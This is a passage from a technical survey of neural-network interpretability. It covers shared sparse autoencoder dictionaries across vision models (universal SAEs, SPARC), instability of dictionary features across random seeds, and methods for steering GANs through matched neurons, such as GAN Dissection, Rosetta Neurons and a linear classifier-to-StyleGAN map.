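L = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − Eᵢ(Aᵢ) Dⱼ‖,

where j runs over the models. They then update the chosen model's encoder and decoder. If an entry meant fur in DINOv2's code and wheels in SigLIP's decoder, the code for a picture of a dog would reconstruct SigLIP's activations badly, so training pushes the two meanings together.

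Reconstructing each model's activations from its own code gave an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for the ViT. Separately trained autoencoders reached about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, so sharing the code reduced accuracy slightly. Reconstructing one model's activations from another's code was less accurate but still better than predicting the mean.

To measure how universal an entry is, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often it was active in each model and calculated the entropy of the three models' shares of that activity, scaled to run from 0 to 1. An entry that is equally active in all three models scores 1. One that is equally active in two and inactive in the third scores log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The scores clustered around 1 and 0.6. More than 1,000 entries were in the cluster around 1, and few entries were specific to a single model.

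This measure ignores which images activate the entry. An entry that was active on 1,000 dog patches in one model, 1,000 car patches in another and 1,000 tree patches in the third would score a perfect 1. The researchers also measured how often an entry was active in all three models on the same patch. Among roughly the 100 most important entries, this happened 50% to 80% of the time. Overall, it happened for only 27% of DINOv2's activations, 34% of SigLIP's and 33% of the ViT's.

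The paper also reports that the most important concepts are the most universal. An entry's importance correlated at 0.63 with the number of patches on which it was active in all three models, and at 0.89 among entries with at least 1,000 such patches. But importance here depends on an entry's average activation over all patches, including those where it is inactive. An entry that is active more often will tend to have both a higher average and more joint activations, so some of this correlation would appear whatever the entries meant. Comparing entries that are active equally often would remove this problem.

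Some entries active only in DINOv2 responded to lines converging towards a vanishing point, or to scenes viewed at an angle. One active only in SigLIP responded to both star shapes and the printed word "star", which fits its training on text.

### Coordinated activation maximisation

The shared numbering makes it easy to ask what a concept looks like to each model. Activation maximisation creates an image that activates a chosen part of a network as strongly as possible, by starting with some image and repeatedly adjusting it by gradient ascent. Thasarathan and colleagues do this for the same entry k in every model, with a separate image for each. For model i, they look for the image x that maximises

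zᵢₖ(x) − λ × penalty(x),

where zᵢₖ(x) is the activation of entry k in model i's code, and the penalty discourages unnatural images. In practice, they fix how much coarse and fine detail the image contains and let the optimiser change only how that detail is arranged.

The resulting images can reveal differences between the models that photographs don't. One entry was active on photographs of brown grass for all three models, but for some models the optimised image also contained birds. Animals and grass often appear together in photographs, and those models' encoders apparently respond to both. DINOv2's images also showed simple patterns, such as curves, at a larger scale than the other models' images did. Because the method optimises each image separately, similar images for one entry are better evidence of a common meaning than joint activity on photographs alone.

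### SPARC makes every network use the same entries

A universal sparse autoencoder encourages models to use an entry in the same way but doesn't require it. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) added a hard constraint in *SPARC*. They trained a dictionary of 8,192 entries on activations from DINOv2, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder, using captioned photographs from the Open Images collection.

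The constraint is called Global TopK. Each stream's encoder computes a number for every entry, and SPARC adds up each entry's numbers across the streams. The 64 entries with the largest totals become active in all three streams. Each stream keeps its own values for those entries, with negative values set to zero.

Suppose there are two streams and three entries, of which only one may be active. If the first stream's encoder gives (5, 3, 0) and the second's gives (1, 4, 2), selecting separately would activate entry 1 in the first stream and entry 2 in the second. Global TopK adds the scores to get (6, 7, 2), so it activates entry 2 in both. If the first stream instead gave (9, 3, 0), the totals would be (10, 7, 2), and entry 1 would be active in both streams even though its score in the second is only 1.

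The loss has two parts. Self-reconstruction asks each stream's code to rebuild its own activations. Cross-reconstruction asks it to rebuild the other streams' activations too:

L = Σₛ error(xₛ, Dₛ(zₛ)) + λ × Σ_{s≠t} error(xₜ, Dₜ(zₛ)),

where xₛ, zₛ and Dₛ are the activations, code and decoder of stream s, and the second sum covers every pair of different streams. Unlike the universal autoencoder, SPARC encodes all the streams at every step.

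To measure whether an entry means the same thing in two streams, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues take the 50 test images that activate it most in each stream and count their labels. The score, a version of the Jaccard similarity, is the sum of each label's smaller count divided by the sum of each label's larger count. If one stream's images have 40 buses and 10 cars and the other's have 30 buses and 20 trucks, the score is 30/(40 + 10 + 20), or 0.43. SPARC averaged 0.80, compared with 0.22 for a universal sparse autoencoder trained on the same activations. The researchers also used the shared code to retrieve images and captions across streams, and to locate objects named in text with DINOv2, which was trained without text.

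### How much of the 0.80 comes from the constraint?

Comparing the four versions of SPARC helps answer this, because each uses a different combination of Global TopK and cross-reconstruction. Without Global TopK, each stream selects its own 64 entries.

| Version | Entries active in all streams | Published score | Estimated score where both streams are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global TopK, cross-reconstruction | 84.4% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
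| Global TopK only | 98.2% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Cross-reconstruction only | 43.6% | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Neither | 85.7% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 45.3% | 0.22 | 0.38 |

Without Global TopK or cross-reconstruction, SPARC is three separate autoencoders, and nothing makes entry 12 in one match entry 12 in another. Its score of 0.17 is therefore close to chance, which is presumably above zero because some labels are common everywhere. Adding Global TopK raises the score by 0.57, and then adding cross-reconstruction raises it by another 0.07. In the other order, cross-reconstruction adds 0.09 and Global TopK adds 0.54. Based on the published scores, Global TopK accounts for 85% to 89% of the total improvement, depending on the order.

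The estimates in the last column allow for dead entries, which are never active. SPARC's average covers all 8,192 entries, and 15.6% of them are dead in every stream. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues don't say how they scored these. If dead entries count as 0, the live ones average 0.80/0.844, or 0.95. If they count as 1, the live ones average 0.77. Zero is more likely, because the published standard error implies that the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.35, and a mixture of 15.6% zeros with live entries at 0.95 would alone give 0.34. The rest of the column applies the same correction to the other versions, counting a pair of streams as 0 whenever the entry is dead in either. With this correction, cross-reconstruction matters more, and the constraint accounts for about 67% to 74% of the improvement.

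Global TopK also changes what the encoders learn, but the constraint itself guarantees only that an entry's candidate images are the same for every stream. With 64 active entries per image and over 110,000 test images, a live entry has about 1,100 candidates on average, and each stream may rank them differently. Two random selections of 50 candidates would have only two or three images in common, but the images might still have similar labels because the entry was selected for all of them.

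A rough calculation gives the size of this effect. On average, 53% of the images that activate a SPARC entry have the entry's most common label. If each image had one label and the other labels never coincided, two random selections of 50 would each average 26.5 images with the common label and 23.5 without it, for a score of 26.5/(26.5 + 23.5 + 23.5), or 0.36. With dead entries counted as zero, ranking the candidates at random would produce about 0.30 of the published 0.80. Both assumptions are crude. Some of the other labels would coincide, which would raise the figure, but real images have several labels, and those that differ would lower it. A direct test would shuffle each stream's values among an entry's candidate images and recalculate the score.

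The comparison of active entries, 84.4% against 45.3%, is much weaker evidence of agreement, because Global TopK almost guarantees that an entry active in one stream is active in the others. The percentage is also not a reliable measure of alignment in general, since the three unconnected autoencoders reached 85.7%, slightly more than SPARC, even though their score was near chance.

SPARC's code for a caption explained 41% of the variance in DINOv2's activations for the corresponding image, but those activations had also influenced which entries in the code were active. A choice of 64 entries from 8,192 can carry more than 500 bits, so some of the information needed for the reconstruction could have come from DINOv2 itself. Encoding the caption alone would remove this leak and show whether the alignment score drops when each stream's active entries are chosen separately.

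The universal autoencoder's 0.22 may not be the best it can do, either. In this comparison, it explained only 11% of the variance in DINOv2's activations from DINOv2's own code, compared with 77% in the original study. The two studies used different versions of the models and different kinds of activation, but a gap that large suggests the method was poorly suited to the new setting or needed more tuning. Another useful baseline would be to train a separate autoencoder for each stream, match their entries afterwards, and score the matched pairs, which would measure how far the networks agree without joint training.

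Even perfect agreement on an entry would not show that each network has its own unit for that concept. Each encoder is a linear map trained on paired images, so it can learn to detect buses in any network whose activations contain that information in linear form. A shared entry is therefore evidence that the networks have information in common, as a similarity score for whole layers would be, and also that one sparse code can describe that information in every network. To find out how much agreement the dictionary's training can produce by itself, one could replace one of the networks with an untrained copy and train the dictionary again.

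Forcing agreement also worsens reconstruction. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues extended SPARC from three streams to ten, the share of DINOv2's variance that its own code explained fell from 69% to 38%.

### Different seeds give different dictionaries

A dictionary can vary even when the network stays the same. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported, from two random seeds, that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found training much less robust. They trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed.

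The entries were paired one to one by cosine similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. An entry counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the 32,768 entries were shared, and only 30% in a dictionary of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

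Many of the entries without counterparts still had clear interpretations, so a single run can miss concepts that another run would find. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active entries per input, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones. The earlier work used smaller ReLU dictionaries, which probably explains much of the conflict.

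In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue that the instability is less damaging than it sounds. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated the chance that each entry would reappear in another run. The similarity cutoff was again 0.7, but it applied only to the decoder. The average chance was about 0.75. About 52% of entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, since the model, dictionary size and definition of a match all differ.

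The unstable entries were less important to the network. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and more of them responded to surface details such as fragments of words. The researchers removed four unstable entries for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable entries still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less.

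Unstable entries from different runs also lay in much the same subspace. This resembles networks A and B, which held the same two features along different axes. To test this idea, Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25. Each run had divided the plane differently. Such differences can therefore produce instability, but the experiment doesn't show that they explain every unstable entry in GPT-2.

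Studies of shared dictionaries could copy a control run on an untrained GPT-2. The share of entries that were stable across seeds fell sharply, yet automatic descriptions of the entries could still score well. Agreement between seeds therefore distinguished a trained network from a random one, but interpretability scores did not reliably do so.

Greater stability often comes at the expense of reconstruction. The table gives results for GPT-2 at similar levels of sparsity.

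| Type of autoencoder | Active entries per input | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each entry) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of TopK entries were still unstable. Pooling entries from several runs and keeping the ones most likely to reappear worked better than longer training. After brief further training, the pooled dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. Other proposals change how the dictionary learns. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) penalises the size of the weights, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the autoencoder with sparse coding, which usually searches for the best code for each input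 instead of computing it with a single encoder. In tests on CLIP, *Beyond SAEs* ranked the methods it compared in the same order whether it paired entries by direction or by the images that activated them.

Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing an entry changes the network's output in the same way as removing its match in a dictionary trained with another seed. In DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed was higher at layer 11 than at layer 6.

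### What unstable entries mean for a shared dictionary

Seed instability changes how to interpret one of the main findings about universal sparse autoencoders. Thasarathan and colleagues compared their shared dictionary with dictionaries trained separately for each model, counting two entries as a match if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.5. They found matches for 23% of the entries for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the ViT, and none for random directions. They concluded that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss.

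But two separately trained dictionaries for the same model might overlap no more than this. Paulo and Belrose found an overlap of 30% to 42% in language models, under a stricter definition of overlap. The right control is to train a second ordinary autoencoder for each vision model with a new seed and measure its overlap with the first. Joint training could explain only the amount by which the original overlap falls below this baseline.

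Instability is also a good reason to train dictionaries jointly. If two networks represent the same subspace, separate autoencoders may divide it along different axes, leaving some entries without a match. Joint training produces one division for both networks, which helps with translating between them, but the entries may still depend on the seed. Universal autoencoders and SPARC both use TopK, which was among the less stable types in GPT-2, and all of SPARC's experiments used one seed. Training the shared dictionary with several seeds would show which entries recur.

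## Steering a GAN by optimising its latent code

A match with a generator neuron is useful because that neuron helps produce the image. If a classifier's neuron responds to the nose in a photograph of a dog, we can search for a latent code that makes the generator's matched neuron respond in the same place. *Rosetta Neurons* used this search to reconstruct photographs, turn dogs into cats and edit generated images without retraining a network. The method builds on the older ideas of searching a generator's latent space for an image that excites a neuron and using single neurons in a GAN to control what it generates.

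### Exciting a classifier neuron through a generator

Activation maximisation, which Thasarathan and colleagues applied to dictionary entries, is an older technique for studying single neurons. Optimising the pixels without constraint tends to produce patterns that excite the neuron strongly but look like nothing recognisable. Researchers first discouraged these with hand-made penalties, such as one on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) searched only among the images that a generator could produce.

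Their generator had learned to rebuild photographs from the activations in one layer of CaffeNet, a classifier very similar to AlexNet. Its latent code y is therefore a list of activations for that layer. To find an image that a neuron prefers, they fixed the weights of both networks and changed only y, so as to maximise

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where a(G(y)) is the neuron's activation on the generated image and ‖y‖ is the length of the code. A small penalty, with λ = 0.005, worked best. They also clipped every entry of the code to a range based on its values for real photographs, which improved the images substantially.

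The images looked far more natural than earlier ones, but some of that could have come from the generator rather than the neuron. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on 2,000 classes, half of which contained altered photographs. For one classifier, the altered photographs were cut into four pieces and shuffled; for another, their colour channels were swapped; and for a third, they were blurred. For the neurons representing altered classes, the same generator produced cut-up, miscoloured or blurred images, so it had not imposed its own layout, colours and sharpness.

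The test doesn't cover context, though. The paper suggests that if the image for a lawn-mower neuron contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron responds to grass. But if most mowers in the generator's training images are on lawns, the generator may add grass even if the neuron doesn't respond to it.

Another experiment is relevant to any method that steers many neurons at once. When the researchers tried to excite two neurons by maximising the sum of their activations, one neuron often dominated, so a search for a bell pepper and a candle could produce only a bell pepper. To get both, they had to penalise the difference between the two activations.

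### Labelling a GAN's neurons and switching them

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) worked directly with the generator's internals. They studied Progressive GANs that had learned to produce scenes such as churches, living rooms and conference rooms. Progressive GAN is an earlier design than StyleGAN.

They first named the neurons. A segmentation network assigned each pixel of the generated images to classes such as "tree" or "sofa". The researchers enlarged each neuron's activation map to the size of the image and marked the pixels where it exceeded a threshold. They then scored each neuron against each class by the intersection over union of the marked pixels and the class's pixels, the measure that Kowal and colleagues used for video concepts. They named each neuron after the class with the highest score. One neuron in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables of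 many shapes, colours and materials. More than one neuron usually matched the same object, and in one layer of a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 neurons matched sofas.

The names matched human judgement fairly well. People who looked at the top images for each of 512 neurons mostly agreed on a word for 201 of them. The segmentation method gave a confident label to 154 of those, and human raters accepted 149. In one of the five disagreements, people had called a neuron "sofa" after seeing its top 20 images, but over 1,000 images it responded mostly to ceilings. The names in the Rosetta dictionaries could be wrong in the same way. The segmentation method had a different limitation, since it had no label for a neuron that drew white bars along the top and bottom of the picture.

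To find out whether a tree neuron actually produces trees, Bau and colleagues intervened directly. They either set a group of neurons to zero (ablation) or forced them to a high constant value, the average they take where the object is present (insertion). The later layers then turned the altered activations into an image. The average causal effect of the group on a class is

(share of pixels in the class after insertion) − (share after ablation),

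averaged over images and locations, and scaled by how common the class is. To find an effective group, they gave every neuron a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it, adjusted the weights by gradient descent with a penalty on large ones, and kept the top 20.

Switching off 20 of 512 neurons removed most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared, and windows in bedrooms were equally hard to remove. The researchers suspect that the GAN treats chairs as a defining part of a conference room. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) switched off the 20 neurons in a church generator that overlapped most with trees. This removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 images, and the generator filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden.

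Bau and colleagues' door-insertion experiments showed that a neuron's effect depends on its surroundings. When they forced the same 20 door neurons to the same values, different buildings got different doors, each with a fitting size and style, but no door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The change also had a larger effect on the later layers near a building than near trees or sky.

The 2018 study also had a control with random neurons. The researchers picked 20 neurons that seemed to cause visible flaws and generated 10,000 images that activated them strongly. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are closer. Switching off the 20 neurons reduced the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random ones left it at 43.17, so the improvement came from those particular neurons.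 This result applies to images chosen because they were likely to be flawed, not to everything the generator produces.

### From activation maps to a latent code

*Rosetta Neurons* doesn't need a segmentation network, because matching with another model picks out the generator neurons. It also changes the latent code instead of forcing neurons to new values. The method begins with a generator G, a discriminative model D, and the pairs already found between them as mutual nearest neighbours:

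1. Pass an input image I through D and record the activation map of each matched neuron. These maps are the targets.
2. Choose a starting latent code z, run it through G, and record the maps of the paired generator neurons.
3. Score how well each generator map agrees with its target.
4. Calculate how the score changes with each number in z, and adjust z to improve it. The weights of both networks stay fixed.
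5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually 500 times, and keep the final image.

Formally, the search looks for the latent code z that minimises

−L_act(z, I) + α × L_reg(z).

The first term rewards agreement between the maps:

L_act(z, I) = average over pairs (j, k) of Σₓ (G(j, x) − μⱼ)(D(k, x) − μₖ) / √(varⱼ × varₖ),

where G(j, x) is the value of generator neuron j at position x, and D(k, x) is the value of its partner on the input image. Like the printed formula for matching, this one doesn't divide by the number of positions, so pairs with larger maps count for more.

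The second term, the regulariser, is the L1 or L2 norm of the latent code, weighted by α. It discourages very large values, which are rare in the random codes used to train a GAN. If the search moves far from those codes, it may reach a region where the generator never learned to make good images.

This objective doesn't include the pixels of the generated image. D runs once, to produce the targets, and the gradient only has to pass back from the generator's matched layers to z. In Nguyen and colleagues' method, the gradient had to pass back through the classifier, the image and the entire generator at every step.

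### Moving a part, or making it appear

The means and variances in the formula come from the whole set of images used for matching, not from the image being scored. This makes the score different from an ordinary correlation and explains why the method can have two effects.

Suppose two matched neurons each take the value 5 at a fifth of all positions across many images, and 0 at the rest. Each neuron then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so its standardised value is (5 − 1)/2 = 2 at an active position and (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5 at an inactive one. Suppose also that we have an image with only four positions.

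| Target map | Generator's map | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Active on the left | Active on the right | −1.5 |
| Active on the left | Inactive | −0.25 |
| Active on the left | Active on the left | 4.75 |
| Inactive | Active on the left | −0.25 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 1 |

If both neurons are active but in different places, the score rises from −1.5 to 4.75 when the generator's response moves to the left. This aligns the generated image with the input image, for example by moving a nose to where the input image has one. The score also rises when the concept appears, if the target is active and the generator's neuron isn't, or when the concept disappears, if the target is inactive.

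An ordinary correlation within one image couldn't do the last of these, because an inactive map is constant, so its standard deviation is zero and the correlation is undefined. The average over the whole set of images shows that the neuron is usually more active than it is in this image.

The example also shows two weaknesses. Making something disappear gains only 1.25 points, while making it appear gains 5, so the objective rewards additions more than removals. More seriously, the score does not peak at a perfect match. If the generator's neuron rises from 5 to 10 in the correct place, the score increases from 4.75 to 9.75, even though the activation is twice its usual level. The regulariser and the range of activations that the generator can produce limit this increase. Neurons that are easy to drive to high values may therefore dominate the average, much as the bell pepper crowded out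 the candle.

The same search can work with a single pair. Running it from several random starting codes produces varied images that share one neuron's activation map. The researchers discovered this way that their "hat" neuron responded to red. Activation maximisation only aims for a high activation, whereas this search also specifies where in the image the neuron should be active.

### Reconstructing photographs

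The only numerical test in *Rosetta Neurons* of what the matches can do for image generation concerns inversion, in which the aim is to find a latent code that reproduces a given photograph. Here the researchers compare the images as well, and minimise

L_rec(G(z), I) + α × L_reg(z) − β × L_act(z, I),

with α = 0.1 and β = 1. L_rec is the reconstruction loss. It can compare pixels, but in this test it was a perceptual loss, which compares the activations that the two images produce in a pretrained network.

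The generator was StyleGAN-XL, which Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) trained on all of ImageNet. It turns a latent code of 64 numbers into a style code of 512 numbers, which controls the layers that draw the image. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so neither code can hold every detail of an arbitrary photograph.

The test used 5,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, five from each class. The baseline minimised the perceptual loss alone.

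| Loss | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual loss only | 13.99 | 0.340 | 0.48 |
| With DINO-ResNet50 matches | 15.06 | 0.360 | 0.45 |
| With CLIP-ResNet50 matches | 15.20 | 0.362 | 0.44 |
| With matches across all models | 15.42 | 0.365 | 0.46 |

PSNR measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale. Using all matches raised it by 1.43, which means the average squared error fell by about 28%. A typical pixel was off by about 20% of the full brightness range before and 17% after, so the images are still rough likenesses. SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, improved slightly. LPIPS, a perceptual distance based on a network's activations, was best with CLIP matches alone.

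Going from CLIP matches to all matches raised PSNR by 0.22 but made LPIPS worse by 0.02, so the results don't show that using more models is always better. If "all matches" refers to the joined dictionary, it includes only generator neurons with a partner in every model. That would leave fewer neurons to steer, with more targets for each, and some of the lost neurons may have mattered for perceptual quality. The paper gives no error bars, but with 5,000 images the improvement over the baseline is unlikely to be due to chance.

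Adding a second goal improves LPIPS, which is surprising at first because the baseline concentrates on a perceptual distance. The researchers suggest that the matched neurons guide the generator's early layers directly and set the rough layout. This would keep the search from settling on a code that is better than its neighbours but whose image is still unlike the photograph. The explanation is reasonable, and if it is right, running the baseline from many starting codes and keeping the best result should close part of the gap in LPIPS.

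It is less clear whether the improvement depends on matched neurons, because the guided search uses information from DINO or CLIP that the baseline lacks. One could supply the same information without matching, by passing the generated image through CLIP at each step and comparing CLIP's activations with those for the photograph. If that worked equally well, the generator's neurons would be unnecessary, though the neuron-based search might still need less computation. Another control would keep the same neurons but shuffle their partners. *Rosetta Neurons* reports neither control, although *GAN Dissection* had shown the value of such a test by comparing its chosen neurons with random ones.

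### Dogs, sketches and cartoons

Because the first version of the objective ignores pixels, the input image doesn't have to resemble anything the generator can produce. The researchers gave photographs of dogs to a discriminative model, then steered a StyleGAN2 trained only on cat pictures. In the examples they show, the cats have the dogs' poses. The shared neurons include ones for noses, ears and contours, so the search can place a cat's nose and ears where the dog's were. They did the same with sketches and cartoons, using cat and horse generators, and the results broadly keep the layout and pose of the input.

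Such translations ordinarily need a network built and trained for the purpose, so it is interesting that they work at all. But the evidence is a set of selected pictures. The generator would have produced a cat whatever the input was, so getting a cat is not evidence about the matches. The relevant test is whether the cat's pose is closer to the dog's than that of a cat generated from a random code. Locating the eyes, nose and ears in a few hundred input and output images would answer this and show how often the method fails.

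The researchers found the pairs, and calculated the means and variances, from generated cats. Using them on a dog also assumes that the discriminative model's neurons respond to dogs' noses much as they do to cats' noses. The assumption is larger for sketches, which lack most of the colour and texture of a photograph. A neuron for fur texture might be inactive over the whole sketch, and the objective would then reward the generator for suppressing fur. The paper's fur-covered results suggest that other neurons, and the limits of the generator, outweigh this effect.

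### Editing a generated image

To edit an image that the generator has already produced, the researchers alter the activation maps of the matched neurons and then search for a latent code that fits the altered maps. They show four kinds of edit:

- To zoom in, they double the size of each map by bilinear interpolation and keep the central part.
- To shift the image, they move each map sideways and fill the gap with zeros. A 4 by 4 map moves by one position and an 8 by 8 map by two, so both move by a quarter of the image's width.
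- To copy and paste, they shift the maps once to the left and once to the right, then join the left half of the first version to the right half of the second.
- To remove an element, they choose one or two neurons by hand and set their maps to the lowest value that each map contains. To add one, they raise the values.

A single row of a map shows how copying works. If the row is (0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0), shifting it two places left gives (0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and shifting it two places right gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0). Joining the two shifted rows gives (0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0), which specifies two objects instead of one. The researchers found it better to start this edit from a random code, whereas they started zooming and removal from the code of the original image.

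Some of the example edits remove beer from a glass, food from a plate, trees, or a lava eruption. Others weaken the jet of water in a fountain or add foam to an espresso. The zooms, shifts and copies used StyleGAN2 and BigGAN, matched with DINO-ResNet50 or CLIP-ResNet50. Sauer and colleagues note that BigGAN has no intermediate latent space like StyleGAN's style codes, which they consider essential for editing images with GANs. The edits suggest that matched neurons can partly make up for the lack of such a space, at least for the pictures shown.

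Each search ran for 500 steps with the Adam algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.1 for StyleGAN2 and 0.01 for BigGAN. The rate rose from zero over the first 25 steps and fell to zero over the last 125. Each inversion or edit took less than five minutes on one A100 GPU.

In a larger example, the researchers used a StyleGAN3 to edit real photographs of faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Matching its neurons to those of a DINO transformer on 1,000 images took 45 minutes. Reconstructing a photograph took 160 seconds, and editing it took 18.4 seconds. They reconstructed the photograph with pivotal tuning, which adjusts the generator's weights to fit one photograph, so the generator did not stay fixed in this case.

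In these edits, the original maps seem to come from the generator itself, since 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 are typical layer sizes for a GAN but not for a ResNet50. If so, the discriminative model only selects the neurons. As a control, the researchers could apply the same zooms and shifts to an equal number of unmatched generator neurons from the same layers, because any set of neurons that records where things are might be enough to shift an image.

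### Why optimise instead of overwriting the neurons?

*GAN Dissection* set neurons to new values and let the later layers generate the image. *Rosetta Neurons* tried the same kind of direct edit but found, without reporting measurements, that it left visible flaws in images from large GANs that cover many classes. A plausible reason is that forcing a few neurons to new values can create a combination of activations that no latent code would produce, so the later layers were not trained on it. Searching for a new latent code avoids this problem because the generator computes all the activations from that code.

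This benefit comes with a loss of precision. The latent code feeds the whole network, so a new code can change any neuron. When an edit targets one or two neurons, the objective doesn't constrain the others. Starting from the original code helps, because the search may find a nearby solution, but a search for an empty glass could also alter the table or the light. The paper doesn't measure how much of the image changes outside the target. A simple remedy would be to add the other matched neurons to the objective, with their original maps as targets.

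Optimising the code also gives weaker evidence about what a neuron does than setting the neuron directly, as Bau and colleagues would have done. Suppose that increasing one number in the latent code makes two generator neurons, A and B, more active. B draws a dog's tongue, while A has no effect on the image because its outgoing weights are zero. A search for a code that raises A will increase that number, which also raises B, so a tongue will appear and A will seem to have drawn it. Setting A directly would leave the image unchanged, showing that A doesn't draw tongues.

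This applies to one published example, in which raising a chosen neuron gives a dog a tongue. The example shows that the neuron's activation and the tongue tend to go together in this generator's images, but not that the neuron produces the tongue. The researchers describe such edits as counterfactual explanations of the neurons, which is too strong unless direct interventions give the same result. Direct interventions have limits too, since a neuron may seem unimportant only because other neurons have the same effect. In a generator of kitchens, Bau and colleagues found many images with large windows in which the neuron that best matched windows was inactive, so other neurons can also produce windows.

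With almost no extra work, the researchers could pass each edited image through the discriminative model and record whether the partner neuron changed as the generator's neuron did. Matching relied on images from random codes, across which the two neurons' activations rose and fell together on average. If they still changed together after a search had pushed one of them to an unusual value, that would be considerably better evidence of a shared concept.

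### Fitting one linear map instead

Searching for a code takes hundreds of steps for every image. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, avoid the search by learning a direct translation from a classifier to a GAN. They use StyleGAN-XL and, for their main results, a ResNet50. For each of several classes, they generate 5,000 images, keep a record of each one's style code w, and pass the image through the classifier to get its activations r. The activations come from the last layer before the output, which has 2,048 neurons. Linear regression then finds the matrix A and constant b for which

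w̃ = Ar + b

is as close as possible to w.

The map turns any set of classifier activations into a style code, and the generator turns the code into a picture. When the researchers passed generated images through the classifier, the map and the generator, the resulting pictures closely resembled the originals. The predicted codes were also much closer to the true codes than the codes of randomly selected images were. But style codes depend partly on the class label, so the map could get fairly close to the true code just by predicting the class correctly. A harder baseline would be the average style code for the image's class.

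To study one classifier neuron, Wehrheim and colleagues change its activation while holding the others fixed, and look at the new image. They found neurons that changed fur colour, the length of a dog's snout or the size of a mushroom's cap. Because the map is linear, adding δ to neuron u's activation moves the predicted style code by δ times the same column of A, whichever image we begin with. Each classifier neuron therefore corresponds to one fixed direction in the space of style codes. This may partly explain why a neuron's effect could look similar across classes, since moving a StyleGAN's style code in one direction tends to produce one kind of change.

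A direct map is fast enough for a complete survey. The researchers varied all 2,048 neurons on 100 images for each of several dog breeds. Doing this for one breed with the search in *Rosetta Neurons*, at up to five minutes an image, could take one GPU nearly two years. A segmentation model, which needed only five labelled images per class for a subset of the classes, measured changes in nine parts, such as ears, legs and eyes. From the change in each part, the researchers calculated a sparsity score,

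s = (√k − (sum of absolute changes) / √(sum of squared changes)) / (√k − 1),

where k is the number of measurements. With nine parts, the score is 1 if only one part changes, 0.79 if two change equally, and 0 if all nine do. Most neurons affected several parts at once. A small number had highly specific effects, for example on the legs or ears alone.

They also passed the altered images back through the classifier. Some single neurons changed the predicted probability of a breed by more than 0.15 on average, and a few did so for several breeds, but none did for the Border Collie. This tests whether the pictures affect the classifier they are supposed to explain, which *Rosetta Neurons* does not do.

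However, the map doesn't match individual neurons, because each classifier neuron contributes to all 512 numbers in the style code. As with a shared dictionary, a good fit shows only that the two spaces have information in common. The classifier's layer also averages over positions, so it has no activation map to shift or copy. Altering one classifier neuron alone, like overwriting a neuron in a GAN, may create a combination of activations that the network never produces on a real image.

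The linking method can also explain a classifier's decisions. Wehrheim and colleagues search for a small change to all 2,048 activations that turns one class into another, such as a pug into a Chihuahua, while a penalty keeps the predicted style code similar. Near the point where the classifier changes its answer, neighbouring images look almost identical, yet the predicted probability jumps. Measuring parts of the image separately revealed gradual changes that are hard to see, such as the ears covering a larger area. So far the method works only with generated images, and it does not extend to vision transformers. They attribute this second limit to the style codes, which don't separate the regions of an image as a transformer's activations do.

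## Steering diffusion and language models

The steering experiments in *Rosetta Neurons* used GANs, but most of the best text-to-image systems are now diffusion models. Some diffusion models have neurons that match those in other networks, but no published experiment seems to have used such matches to steer a diffusion model. Researchers have tested other ways of steering these models.

### The failure with diffusion models in 2023

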